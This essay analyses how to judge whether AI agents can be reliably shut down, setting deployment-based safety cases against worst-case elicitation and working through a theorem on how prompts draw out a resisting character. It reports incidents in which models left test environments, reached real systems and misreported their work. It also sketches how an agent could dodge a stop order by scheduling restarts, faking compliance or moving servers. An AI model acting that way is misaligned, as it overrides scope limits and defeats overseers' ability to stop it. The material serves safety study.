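Shutdown is closer to an accident than to misuse. The person giving the order usually wants the agent to know who is asking and why, so the argument from hidden information mostly doesn't apply. The remaining argument for judging a model by its deployment is that shutdown failures happen there. A failure needs a running process, an authorised person who orders it to stop, a channel that carries the order, and work that continues afterwards. The weights affect whether the agent tries to continue, but whether it succeeds also depends on its permissions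 and on whether an operator can end the process without its cooperation. One firm can therefore have a serious shutdown problem while another running the same weights has none.

The formula for the default-character standard gives the same result. A context in which the model always resists has r(c) = 1, but if that context never occurs in deployment, then p(c) = 0 and it adds nothing to the average. A model that could play a resisting character, but never does in a given deployment, poses no shutdown problem there. For example, a company that uses a model to sort invoices, with fixed instructions and no tools, needn't worry that a novelist could get the same model to write convincingly as HAL 9000, a fictional computer that resists shutdown.

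Tests before release usually can't show that a context never occurs in deployment, because they are too small to rule out one that turns up in 1 of every 100,000 stop orders.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. They argue that red teams will always find that someone can misuse the model, and therefore recommend using red teams to learn what attackers can now do, and putting most defences outside the model. By the same reasoning, knowing that some prompt produces a defiant character is of little use to an operator, who would learn more from testing what that character could do with the deployment's tools and permissions.

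### The stop control as part of the machine

For decades, safety engineers have assessed systems in the setting where they are used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" assessment, and use "upstream" for assessing a general model before anyone has decided what it will be used for. They compare the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be the ability to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. Engineers could not tell which control the robot needs by examining it alone.

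Engineers set out such a judgement in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. They start with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Then they design the system so that no single failure can cause the hazard. For a coding agent, the hazard might be that work continues after an authorised stop order. Its causes would include a model that keeps working despite the order, a message that never arrives, a harness that restarts interrupted jobs and an operator who lacks the right key. The engineer judges the stop mechanism, the agent's permissions and the monitoring as well as the model.

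Suppose the firm with the coding assistant issues 10,000 stop orders to overnight jobs, and the assistant ignores 3% of them, or 300. The firm then adds a control that ends the process on the server one minute after any stop order. The control fails once in every 200 uses, whatever the assistant does. The expected number of jobs that keep running is now:

10,000 × 0.03 × 0.005 = 1.5

The number has dropped from 300 to 1.5 without any change to the weights. But the multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose the assistant also has permission to schedule jobs, and it schedules its own restart in a tenth of the cases where it ignores the order. The server control then fails to stop those 30 jobs and about 1.35 of the other 270, for a total of about 31, roughly twenty times as many as before.

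Engineers look for shared causes that can defeat several controls at once. McDermid and colleagues see this risk in proposals to have one AI system guard another, because two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations. If an agent delays obeying a stop order because its task is nearly finished, a monitor built from the same weights might well approve the delay.

They also note that engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure per million operations, while attempts to get around a general model's safety training can succeed in tens of percent of tests. They add that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context of use, though it looks far too high. Likewise, a firm could accept Qwen's 11.7% failure rate on Terminal-Bench if the agent edits a disposable copy of some code and anyone can kill the process, but not if the agent controls a live payment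 system.

### Where the model still matters

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. His point is about where to fix problems, so it is compatible with much of their view. A manufacturer can improve a brake even though judging whether it is good enough requires knowing the car.

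The reply still has some force for shutdown, because a developer who trains a model to stop reliably improves every deployment, including those run by firms that never thought about a stop mechanism. The choice of model also matters when the setting stays the same, as the gap between Fable 5 and Qwen in ShutdownMod showed.

As long as the controls hold, the deployment view also permits a system that has an incentive to resist shutdown but lacks the means, which Soares and colleagues warned against. Permitting this seems acceptable for an agent that edits code in a sealed environment, but less so as agents get better at finding ways around controls, because an agent can then change the setting that the engineer took as given. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that several of its models had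 broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

McDermid and colleagues review a scheme for AI safety cases in which a developer can argue that a model is unable to cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, that existing controls would prevent the outcome, or that the model could cause it but won't because it reliably behaves as intended. The deployment view can rest on the controls while they are clearly stronger than the agent. Once they aren't, it also needs evidence about the deployed model's character.

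### A claim that could turn out false

A firm can use context as an excuse by dismissing any bad result as coming from some other setting. David Manheim argues that a safety claim needs to state what would count as failure, which is a good remedy. An engineer rates a metal rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range, and the rod has failed if it bends under those conditions. People who test language models usually check for known failures without setting comparable limits, so a good result doesn't establish that the model is safe for any particular use. Manheim concludes that a released model is unsafe unless its developer has said what it is safe for and tested it against a relevant standard.

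That conclusion goes a little too far. An untested agent may in fact stop every time, just as a rod without a certificate is no weaker for lacking one. But the firm has no good reason to say that the agent will stop. Using it anyway may be reckless, but a reckless decision by the firm doesn't show that anything is wrong with the agent.

For the coding assistant, the firm might make a claim that testing could show to be false: "After a signed stop order, every process the job has started ends within 60 seconds, in at least 99.9% of cases, for jobs of up to eight hours on test data." The limits in the claim also show which cases the firm has no evidence about, such as a job on the live customer database.

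The developer of a general model can't easily write such a claim, because it doesn't know what customers will do with the model. Carmakers face a smaller version of this problem. One of their standards allows engineers to analyse a component as a "safety element out of context", before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on an electric vehicle, found this difficult even for a motor. Carmakers might fit one to every wheel, put one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels, and the analysis had to cover all these arrangements. A language model has far more uses than a motor, and its users can adapt it after release.

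Approval also goes out of date. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a government institute tests a fixed version of a model, and the evaluation remains valid until the developer's next update. A system that keeps learning while people use it has no fixed version. Even when the weights stay the same, a customer can connect new tools or start running longer jobs, and each change calls for a new test. One firm with one assistant can manage this, but a developer with thousands of business customers won't see most of the changes.

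This also makes it hard to say who is responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people like to think of safety as a property of the model partly because liability would then be clear: companies would be liable if their models' safety guarantees failed, and not otherwise. In a shutdown failure, the developer may know how the model behaves under pressure while only the customer knows that the agent can schedule its own jobs, so neither has enough information to write the safety case alone.

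### When the evaluators were wrong about the setting

The people judging an agent do not always know where it is running. In 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in total. All six were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to find information that testers have hidden on another machine. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world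 systems during testing* (2026).

In these incidents, the models failed to stay within scope. Nobody had ordered them to stop, so the incidents are not direct evidence of how they respond to such an order. They do show that a judgement based on context can go badly wrong when the judges are mistaken about the context. The earliest of the six runs dates from April, and Anthropic found them only in late July. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports another case from January 2026, which the first review missed because it overlooked a batch of transcripts.

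Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%. A firm that tolerated scope breaches in up to 1% of runs would have considered that rate excellent, since it is less than 1/200 of the limit. Yet in four of those runs a model got into one organisation's production database, and in another a model's code ran on 15 real systems. An average over contexts doesn't measure how bad each failure is. For work where a single failure can do this much damage, the threshold t has to be far lower than 1%.

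Anthropic's explanation changed over the following month. In July, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, and said the behaviour would have been blocked by the safeguards on its released models, which it had switched off for these tests. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed operational security and two alignment problems. The first was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted evidence of a real internet connection in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was recklessness in pursuing a narrow task.

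The August explanation fits the evidence better. Once there were signs that the targets were real, the three models behaved differently from one another. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early but then convinced itself otherwise. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, and the three exercises did differ. But in separate testing, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions, which a false statement about the network can't explain.

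Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the setting varied less. It trained a model on 80 environments where the model could earn rewards by cheating, then tested it on simulated cybersecurity tasks. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. O'Keefe's point holds here, since changing the training changed the model's behavior in the same simulations.

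Anthropic changed both the test setup and the training. It had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, a design that safety engineers try to avoid. It has since built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or leave the environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person, all without needing the agent's cooperation. Anthropic also asked outside evaluators to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment, because an instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, whereas a description would mislead the model. In training, Anthropic repaired or removed environments that rewarded cheating.

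In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an initial eight-week investigation. More cases came to light in October, some from evaluations that were meant to use live websites. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, while working through sample tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system flagged it as spam. A Japanese-language report by ITmedia (2026) describes another case, in which the same model was told to fill in a form without submitting it, but submitted it because it wrongly expected a confirmation page to follow. Anthropic decided to cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work.

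### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests of whether the model stayed within its authorised scope. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation or on how it told users about its work. In some tests, it proceeded without asking permission or did not accurately report what it had done. OpenAI had made the model less prone to slack off on difficult tasks, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds.

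The false reports bear on corrigibility even though neither account mentions a refusal to shut down. People can't decide to stop an agent in time if it misinforms them about what it is doing, and the 2015 definition rules out deceiving the programmers.

OpenAI's decision gives some support to each side. Jain said that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, so the required standard depends on the setting. OpenAI had also designed this model to work in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, with less human help. But it held back the model rather than release it with narrower permissions. A developer about to release a model into many settings at once can't assess each one, so part of its judgement has to be about the model itself.

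Tests of the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, show how much such a judgement depends on the test. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation, according to Mint. Both results can be right because they come from different situations. In a change log for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

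On 20 September, a different OpenAI model, running as an agent that was supposed to work offline during training, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. No test of the weights could have predicted that delay, which depended on who received the alert and what they had the authority to do. For this reason, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that risk assessments should cover the organisation around an AI system as well as its technology. A company that says it can stop its agent should know how long that takes, including outside working hours.

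OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the incident and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after holding back the earlier version. Bloomberg's account of the launch covers office work and benchmark scores but gives no results for staying within scope, so it doesn't show whether the new model is better behaved or OpenAI is relying on stronger controls.

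## Why judge a model by the worst character that can be drawn out?

A model's average behavior in ordinary use is a good guide to its future failures as long as nobody is choosing the situations it faces, but an attacker does choose them. Computer security has the longest experience with this problem, and most arguments for judging a model by the worst character that can be drawn out borrow from that field.

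### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier contrasts engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. One of his examples is a student who picked up her car after a service at a dealership by giving only her last name. Someone with a security mindset wonders who else could get the car that way, while most customers would just be glad it was so easy. Even if the dealership had returned ten thousand cars without a theft, its owner would still know very little about what would happen once a thief learned the trick.

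Eliezer Yudkowsky put numbers on this in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. The chance that a random input is a bad one is:

10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰

If the program were tested on a billion random inputs a second, it would not misbehave before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program may still find an input that makes it misbehave. The average of r(c) over random inputs is practically zero, while the maximum is 1, so the two standards give nearly opposite results.

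Yudkowsky also distinguishes two ways of defending a system. A programmer who fears that someone will read the file of users' passwords may encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere. Yudkowsky calls this "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them. But the computer can still reconstruct the passwords, so an attacker may find a way to make it do so. Hiding seven keys adds little protection, because anyone who has found two has probably found a way around the whole scheme. A better design stores only a hash, a value that the computer can calculate from a password but can't turn back into one. An attacker who reads the file then doesn't get the passwords, so the designer no longer needs to assume that nobody can read it.

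On this view, people should trust a design because they have a sound argument that it can't fail, resting on as few assumptions as possible, and not because it hasn't failed yet. Yudkowsky acknowledges that such a design can still be broken, for example when a user chooses "password" as a password. He adds that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

A developer who collects hostile prompts and trains the model to resist each of them is practising ordinary paranoia. The equivalent of the hash would be a design in which stopping doesn't depend on the character's cooperation. Yudkowsky suggests something close to this for advanced AI. He would make the system wait for an operator's "yes" before continuing, since nobody may be there to say "no" in time. The firm with the coding assistant could let the permissions of every overnight job expire after an hour unless a programmer renews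 them. The job would then end without a stop order, so a hostile character could not keep working just by ignoring one.

So far, the security mindset supports better controls, which safety engineers also favour, and doesn't require judging every character the weights can produce. But Yudkowsky would not rely on controls alone. Like Soares and colleagues, he thinks designers should not build a system held back only by a lack of ability.

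He also takes harmless failures seriously. His example comes from *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Companies used to send automatic emails from invented addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, some of which contained bank details. A character that resists correction in a chat window without tools is a failure of the same kind. It does no harm there, but it shows that post-training didn't remove all such characters, so a firm can't ignore it if it gives an agent wide permissions on the assumption that they were all removed.

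### Six reasons to assume the worst

People who defend worst-case assumptions about AI often conflate several reasons for them. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) distinguishes six, most of which are poor reasons for judging a language model by its worst character.

The most relevant reason to judge a model by its worst case is that someone is optimising against you. If ten people check a hostile AI's plans for hidden tricks, the AI will probably find one they miss. It doesn't help that only a tiny share of possible plans are disastrous, because the AI is looking for those. Shlegeris agrees with Yudkowsky that people in this position need systems they can strongly argue are infallible. Someone who searches a model for a character that resists correction puts the model's operator in the same position.

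A bad outcome can also be likely because most possible outcomes are bad, even if nobody is selecting for them. Some researchers argue that training can produce a deceptive model in more ways than it can produce a reliably honest one. Shlegeris points out that this is a claim about proportions. If half of the models that training might find were safe, training would have a 50% chance of producing a safe one. Fiction contains many machines that fight their own shutdown, so characters that resist shutdown might be common among those a base model writes. But post-training doesn't pick a character at random, and most of the default characters in ShutdownMod stopped nearly every time. Anyone who relies on this argument has to estimate how often bad characters occur, which is what the default-character standard does.

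Cryptographers assume the worst for a different reason. They design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works in that case also works in easier ones. Likewise, a model that passed a worst-case test would be safe to stop in every deployment that the budget covers, including the thousands that its developer never sees. That makes the worst-elicitable-character standard an excellent research goal. It's a weaker basis for a verdict, because a model that fails may still be easy to stop in most deployments. Shlegeris adds that the pessimistic assumption must not make the problem impossible, and there is a proof that it may do so when prompts have no limit.

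Two more reasons concern where to put effort. Suppose the chance P of a good outcome is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the progress researchers have made minus the difficulty of the problem. An extra unit of progress then raises P at the rate:

P(1 − P)

This is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%, so work is roughly 25 times as valuable at 50%. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore prepare for worlds that are worse than expected, and someone who expects disaster should prepare for worlds that are better than expected. Shlegeris finds an example of the second case in Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, where the security expert thinks a careless project is so unlikely to succeed that small improvements aren't worth her time. Because this advice depends on how optimistic someone is, it can't settle whether a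 particular model is corrigible.

The other reason about effort is that many unlikely failures add up. If there are 100 independent ways for a stop order to fail in a given year, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

That is a good reason to look for strange cases and fix them, even one at a time. But the danger comes from the hundred combined, and a judge who reported only the maximum would give 0.1%, the figure for the likeliest one.

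Finally, people tend to be too optimistic about their plans, as Ryan Greenblatt told Shlegeris. Under either standard, a firm can allow for that by lowering its threshold from 1% to 0.1%, or by assuming that its tests missed some failures.

### Does existence matter, or frequency?

Shlegeris wrote his post after catching himself confusing the first two reasons. A misaligned AI looks for gaps in its developers' defences, so blocking some of its strategies achieves little if others remain. The training process doesn't look for gaps. If a few of the models it could produce are dangerous, the risk depends on how common they are, because a model that is never produced does no harm. His test is whether anyone is searching for the bad case, since only then does its existence matter regardless of how common it is.

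A character's rarity makes it hard to draw out only if the person searching for it can't tell when he is getting closer. A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion combinations, and a thief who tries them at random will need billions of attempts. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, he needs at most 100. A person trying to draw out a character usually gets similar feedback, because he can read each reply and see whether it is closer to what he wants.

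The test therefore depends on how much of the context each searcher controls, whether he can see the results of his attempts, and what a resisting character could do once someone finds it. Four searchers are worth comparing.

A malicious user writes the prompts, reads every reply and can start again as often as he likes. Since attempts to get around safety training often succeed, he can probably draw out a character that resists being stopped. This often makes no difference, because he is the only person entitled to stop the session and he wants it to continue. It matters when someone else is entitled to stop it and tries to. For example, an employee might use the firm's coding assistant to copy a customer database, and the security team might order it to halt. A character prepared in advance could delay halting, falsely report that it has stopped, or move the remaining work into a scheduled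 job. It can do only what the session's permissions allow, so a control outside the session limits the damage.

**A third party who plants text** in a web page or a code file controls much less of the context than a malicious user does, and usually can't watch what happens. But he can often practise on the same model through its public interface and plant only the text that worked. He also gains more than the malicious user, because the agent that reads his text has the firm's permissions, which he lacks. In ShutdownMod, planted false stop orders made some agents stop, but text that tells an agent to ignore its operator might work more or less often. A worst-case test of an agent that reads the open web most needs to imitate this third party's search. Its budget should cover the text an outsider could plant, with no access to the agent's instructions.

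Someone who fine-tunes the model can change the weights himself and take his time testing the result, so he is the most likely to get a character that resists being stopped. But that character runs on his machine, while the firm's assistant still has its old weights and stops as often as before. His copy can hurt the firm if he gets it into the firm's systems, for instance by passing it off as the original download, and a firm can guard against that by checking the file. Otherwise, the people who may need to stop his copy are outsiders, such as a hosting company or the police, and a test of the firm's assistant doesn't measure their chances of stopping it.

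**The model's own pursuit of a task** is an unusual case because nobody wants the model to resist. The model is looking for a way to finish the task, and an order to stop is an obstacle. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky's security expert says that the "optimization part" matters more than the adversary, since any strong, systematic pressure towards an outcome can push a system into states its designers never considered. Scott Garrabrant argues in *Optimization Amplifies* that optimisation, hostile or not, drastically changes small probabilities and errors. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares a capable system, which may find unforeseen ways to achieve its aim, to the intelligent attackers in computer security.

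An agent can get round a stop control without taking on a different character. In the maths experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, nobody had asked the models that got round the shutdown script to play a rebellious machine. Shlegeris's test gives a split result in such a case. Training didn't select for resistance as such, so it matters how often an agent starts looking for a way past a stop control. Once it has started, it matters whether a way past exists, because the agent may well find it. A firm therefore needs to test the default character to measure how often agents start looking, and to search its controls for weaknesses as an attacker would. Every long job involves an agent that could start such a search, even if the firm has no enemies.

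### Is machine learning like computer security?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks that intuitions from security are a poor guide to machine learning. Neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin other machines. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a network does little damage, whereas swapping a computer's processor and hard drive would stop the computer working. Doubling a model's size usually improves it, but doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tank may make the rocket explode.

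These examples show that networks survive careless changes, but an attacker chooses changes carefully, and the examples don't show that networks survive those. Pope's other argument is better. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the attacks that still work. But a training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because the training procedure doesn't adapt to defeat it. Pope accepts that some users attack a model after its release, but he argues that those attacks come from the users and that ChatGPT isn't trying to break its own rules.

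Pope also compares models with people. Extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, however moral they are, but we don't conclude that everyone is bad. He asks whether a person or an AI system moves towards or away from situations that break its values. An agent's choices affect p(c). For example, an agent that notices and reports an attempt to change its character makes contexts with a high r(c) rarer. Neither a maximum over every context an attacker can reach nor an average with fixed weights measures this effect.

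Pope's evidence was conversations in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 disapproved of attacks on themselves after he had adjusted the prompts. The incidents Anthropic reported in 2026 are a better test of his idea because they record what models did. A research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, whereas Mythos 5 talked itself out of that conclusion. By Pope's criterion, the research model behaved much better, although an attacker might be able to draw a bad character out of either.

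The comparison with people is limited, because nobody can put the same person through a thousand ordeals, wipe his memory after each one, and then use the most effective on a million copies of him. An attacker can do roughly this with a language model, so a weakness that would be excusable in one person can be exploited in every deployment at once.

One commenter replied to Pope that computer security is different because the system is "thinking back". If current methods work only because models aren't thinking about them, the commenter asked, will they still work on models that are? Pope answered that the laws of training aren't adversaries, but that a misaligned AI would be one and would call for the security mindset. The commenter accepted both points, but the two still disagreed about how often training leads to such an AI. The commenter thought that good values are a narrow target that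 most ways of training will miss, while Pope thought that large pretrained models had already brought enormous progress.

Their disagreement is about how to get a good default character, and there Pope seems right that frequency is what matters. It doesn't weaken the concern about malicious users and planted text, since Pope himself expects attackers in deployment. He was arguing against applying the security mindset to research on giving models good values in training. But an agent that reads strangers' text while holding a firm's passwords is much closer to the systems security engineers usually defend.

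Even where there are attackers, the worst case doesn't settle every decision. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* who had worked in consulting noticed that large, successful companies often have poor defences against fraud. Fraud makes up a small share of their costs each year, and they would go bankrupt only if the losses grew a hundredfold, so they may not be making a mistake. They can plan around how often fraud happens because each loss is small and the number of fraudsters is fairly stable. A firm could treat hijacked agents the same way, but only where one successful attack can't cost more than a decade of small losses.

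Schneier wants people to think like attackers, but he also objects to basing decisions on the worst case. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) complains that people imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain, which leaves out half of the cost-benefit analysis. These positions are consistent, since a person can search for failures as an attacker would and still weigh them against the benefits. A strict standard would refuse to call any model corrigible if a skilled attacker can draw out a resisting character. If all current models fail that standard, it doesn't help a buyer choose between Fable 5 and Qwen, despite the wide gap between them in ShutdownMod.

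### Does an attacker need a resisting character?

A person who controls the machine can keep a model running whether or not its character resists being stopped. He can ignore requests to shut it down, or write a few lines of code that restart the process whenever it ends. This objection is strongest when he has fine-tuned his own copy, and it suggests that a character he trains to resist shutdown adds nothing to the danger.

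Security experience gives the objection some support. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier (2023) reminds researchers who study elaborate attacks on models that attackers will probably get into most machine-learning systems through insecure software. Someone who wants a firm's agent to keep running may find it easier to break into the server that hosts it than to manipulate the agent's character.

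A restart script handles only the interruptions that its author foresaw, and it's useless once the hosting company closes the account or cuts the power. A capable agent that is trying to stay in operation could notice the hosting company's first warning at three in the morning, rent another server, move its files, and write a plausible reply to the complaint. The attacker may lack the skill or patience to do all this. If the model is weak, the character adds little to the script, but if the model plans better than the attacker, the character could make the difference between an hour's outage and a process that nobody manages to end.

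That answer needs a correction, because a character that resists everyone would also hinder the attacker. He would prefer one that stops whenever he tells it to and resists anyone else who tries to stop it. Such a character could look corrigible in his tests, but whether it is corrigible depends on who has the authority to stop it. If a court has ordered the hosting company to shut the process down, the character is not corrigible. He might not need to draw out a hostile personality, since an obedient assistant that plans around the shutdown because he asked it to keep his service online would serve him just as well.

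A worst-case test should therefore include polite requests for help evading an authorised stop, as well as more dramatic attempts to draw out a rebellious character. If a model refused to help however an attacker asked or retrained it, he could still run it in a loop, but he would have to do the planning himself.

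## Can any language model pass a worst-case test without limits?

Probably no model can pass the worst-elicitable-character standard if testers can prompt and retrain it without limit. Retraining is the obvious way to make a model fail, but a 2023 theorem implies that prompts alone are enough, as long as a resisting character has any nonzero weight in the model and a few other assumptions hold.

### How a prompt shifts the odds

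Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved the theorem using a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour. A model's expected score is the average score of the sentences it might write next. For example, a sentence that resists an authorised shutdown order could score −1 and one that accepts it +1.

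They then write the model as a mixture of two parts:

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

P(s) is the probability that the model produces the text s. P₋ is a badly behaved part, which here would cover all the characters that resist shutdown, and P₊ is a well-behaved part. The weight α is the share of P₋ before anyone writes a prompt.

A prompt changes the shares because it is evidence about which part is writing. Someone who opens a novel in the middle and reads that the ship's computer has locked the crew out of the control room will expect the computer to go on resisting. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the badly behaved part after a prompt s are:

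α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

If the prompt is a thousand times more probable under P₋ than under P₊, the odds rise a thousandfold.

The distinguishability, β, measures how fast this happens. For each new sentence in text written by the badly behaved part, we can divide its probability under that part by its probability under the other part. The two parts are β-distinguishable if the logarithm of this ratio is more than β on average, however much text came before. Each sentence then adds at least about β to the log-odds in favor of the badly behaved part.

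The theorem also requires the badly behaved part to stay bad, with an expected score of at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt whatsoever. Under these conditions, for any positive ε, some prompt brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. The guaranteed length of that prompt, in sentences, is:

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence adds 1 to the log-odds. The log-odds start at about −13.8, the natural logarithm of one in a million, so the two parts reach even odds after about 14 sentences. Reaching a 99% share, which corresponds to log-odds of 4.6, takes about 19 sentences. With ε at 0.01, the theorem's bound is slightly higher, at 13.8 + 4.6 + 1.4, or about 20 sentences.

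| Starting weight α | Sentences to even odds | Sentences to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 12 |
| 1 in a million | 14 | 19 |
| 1 in a billion | 21 | 26 |

Cutting α a thousandfold adds only about 7 sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. In ordinary use, the same cut could make resistance a thousand times rarer, so a developer can greatly improve a model by the default-character standard while barely delaying someone trying to draw out another character. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes adversarial training aimed at incorrigible behaviour. If such training only lowers α, an attacker just needs a slightly longer prompt.

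Post-training might make his prompt shorter. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large in a post-trained model as in its base model, and they conjecture that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to tell apart from good behaviour. Suppose a base model has an α of 1 in 1,000 and a β of 0.2, so he needs about 35 sentences to reach even odds. If post-training cuts α to one in a million but raises β to 1, he needs about 14. The post-trained model would then be better by the default-character standard but worse by the worst-elicitable-character standard.

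In this framework, some common defences increase the guaranteed length. If the developer puts good instructions in front of the prompt, it grows in proportion to their length. If the developer samples n replies and keeps the best, it grows by log(n)/β, so choosing among 1,000 replies adds about 7 sentences when β is 1. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user has to write more to outweigh them.

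Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Meta's Llama 2 models. They could not isolate a badly behaved part of a real model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable. Their estimates of α and β implied that about three sentences would make the 13-billion-parameter chat model disagreeable, and it took roughly that many. Adding default instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

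### Which assumptions could fail?

Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies only to behaviour that comes from a lasting character within the model, though their abstract claims the result for any behaviour that a model has a finite probability of showing. For example, a model that ignores one stop order in a million purely at random, regardless of what it has read, always has some chance of resisting, but no prompt can raise that chance. Such a model has no part that keeps resisting, because the probability of a long run of resisting sentences shrinks towards zero with every sentence.

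Almost any language model can be written as a sum of two parts, since its training text comes from many sources that can be sorted into better and worse. The stronger assumption is that the worse part keeps its character over a long text and stays distinguishable from the rest. That seems reasonable for a model trained on fiction, where a computer that resists shutdown in one chapter usually still resists in the next.

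Sentences may not all add the same amount to the log-odds. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers from an unpleasant character, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, and measured how often its next answer fitted that character. The rate stayed low at first, rose suddenly and levelled off, as Bayes' rule predicts, but the evidence grew less than in proportion to the number of examples. Their Bayesian model's predictions on unseen data correlated at 0.98 with the real results.

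If the log-odds rose more slowly, with the square root of the number of sentences, a character with a weight of one in a million would need about 191 sentences to reach even odds instead of 14. Cutting its weight a thousandfold would add almost 240 sentences instead of 7. A long enough prompt would still succeed unless the total evidence had a ceiling. For example, if the first sentence added 1 to the log-odds and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total could never exceed 2, and the odds could rise only about sevenfold.

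Bigelow and colleagues also used activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity directly. Its effect on the log-odds added to that of the examples. A person with access to a model's internals can therefore start much closer to the sudden rise than the prompt alone would suggest, so a budget has to cover that access as well as prompt length.

The theorem holds only if α is above zero, so a developer could escape it by removing the resisting part altogether. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found little sign that ordinary post-training does this. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B started with a lower probability of harmful behaviour than the base version, but the behaviour returned with enough examples in the prompt. Their Bayesian formula fit real models only about as well as three other curves, with an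 average error of 0.163 against 0.160 to 0.168, so they do not claim to have shown that language models reason by Bayes' rule.

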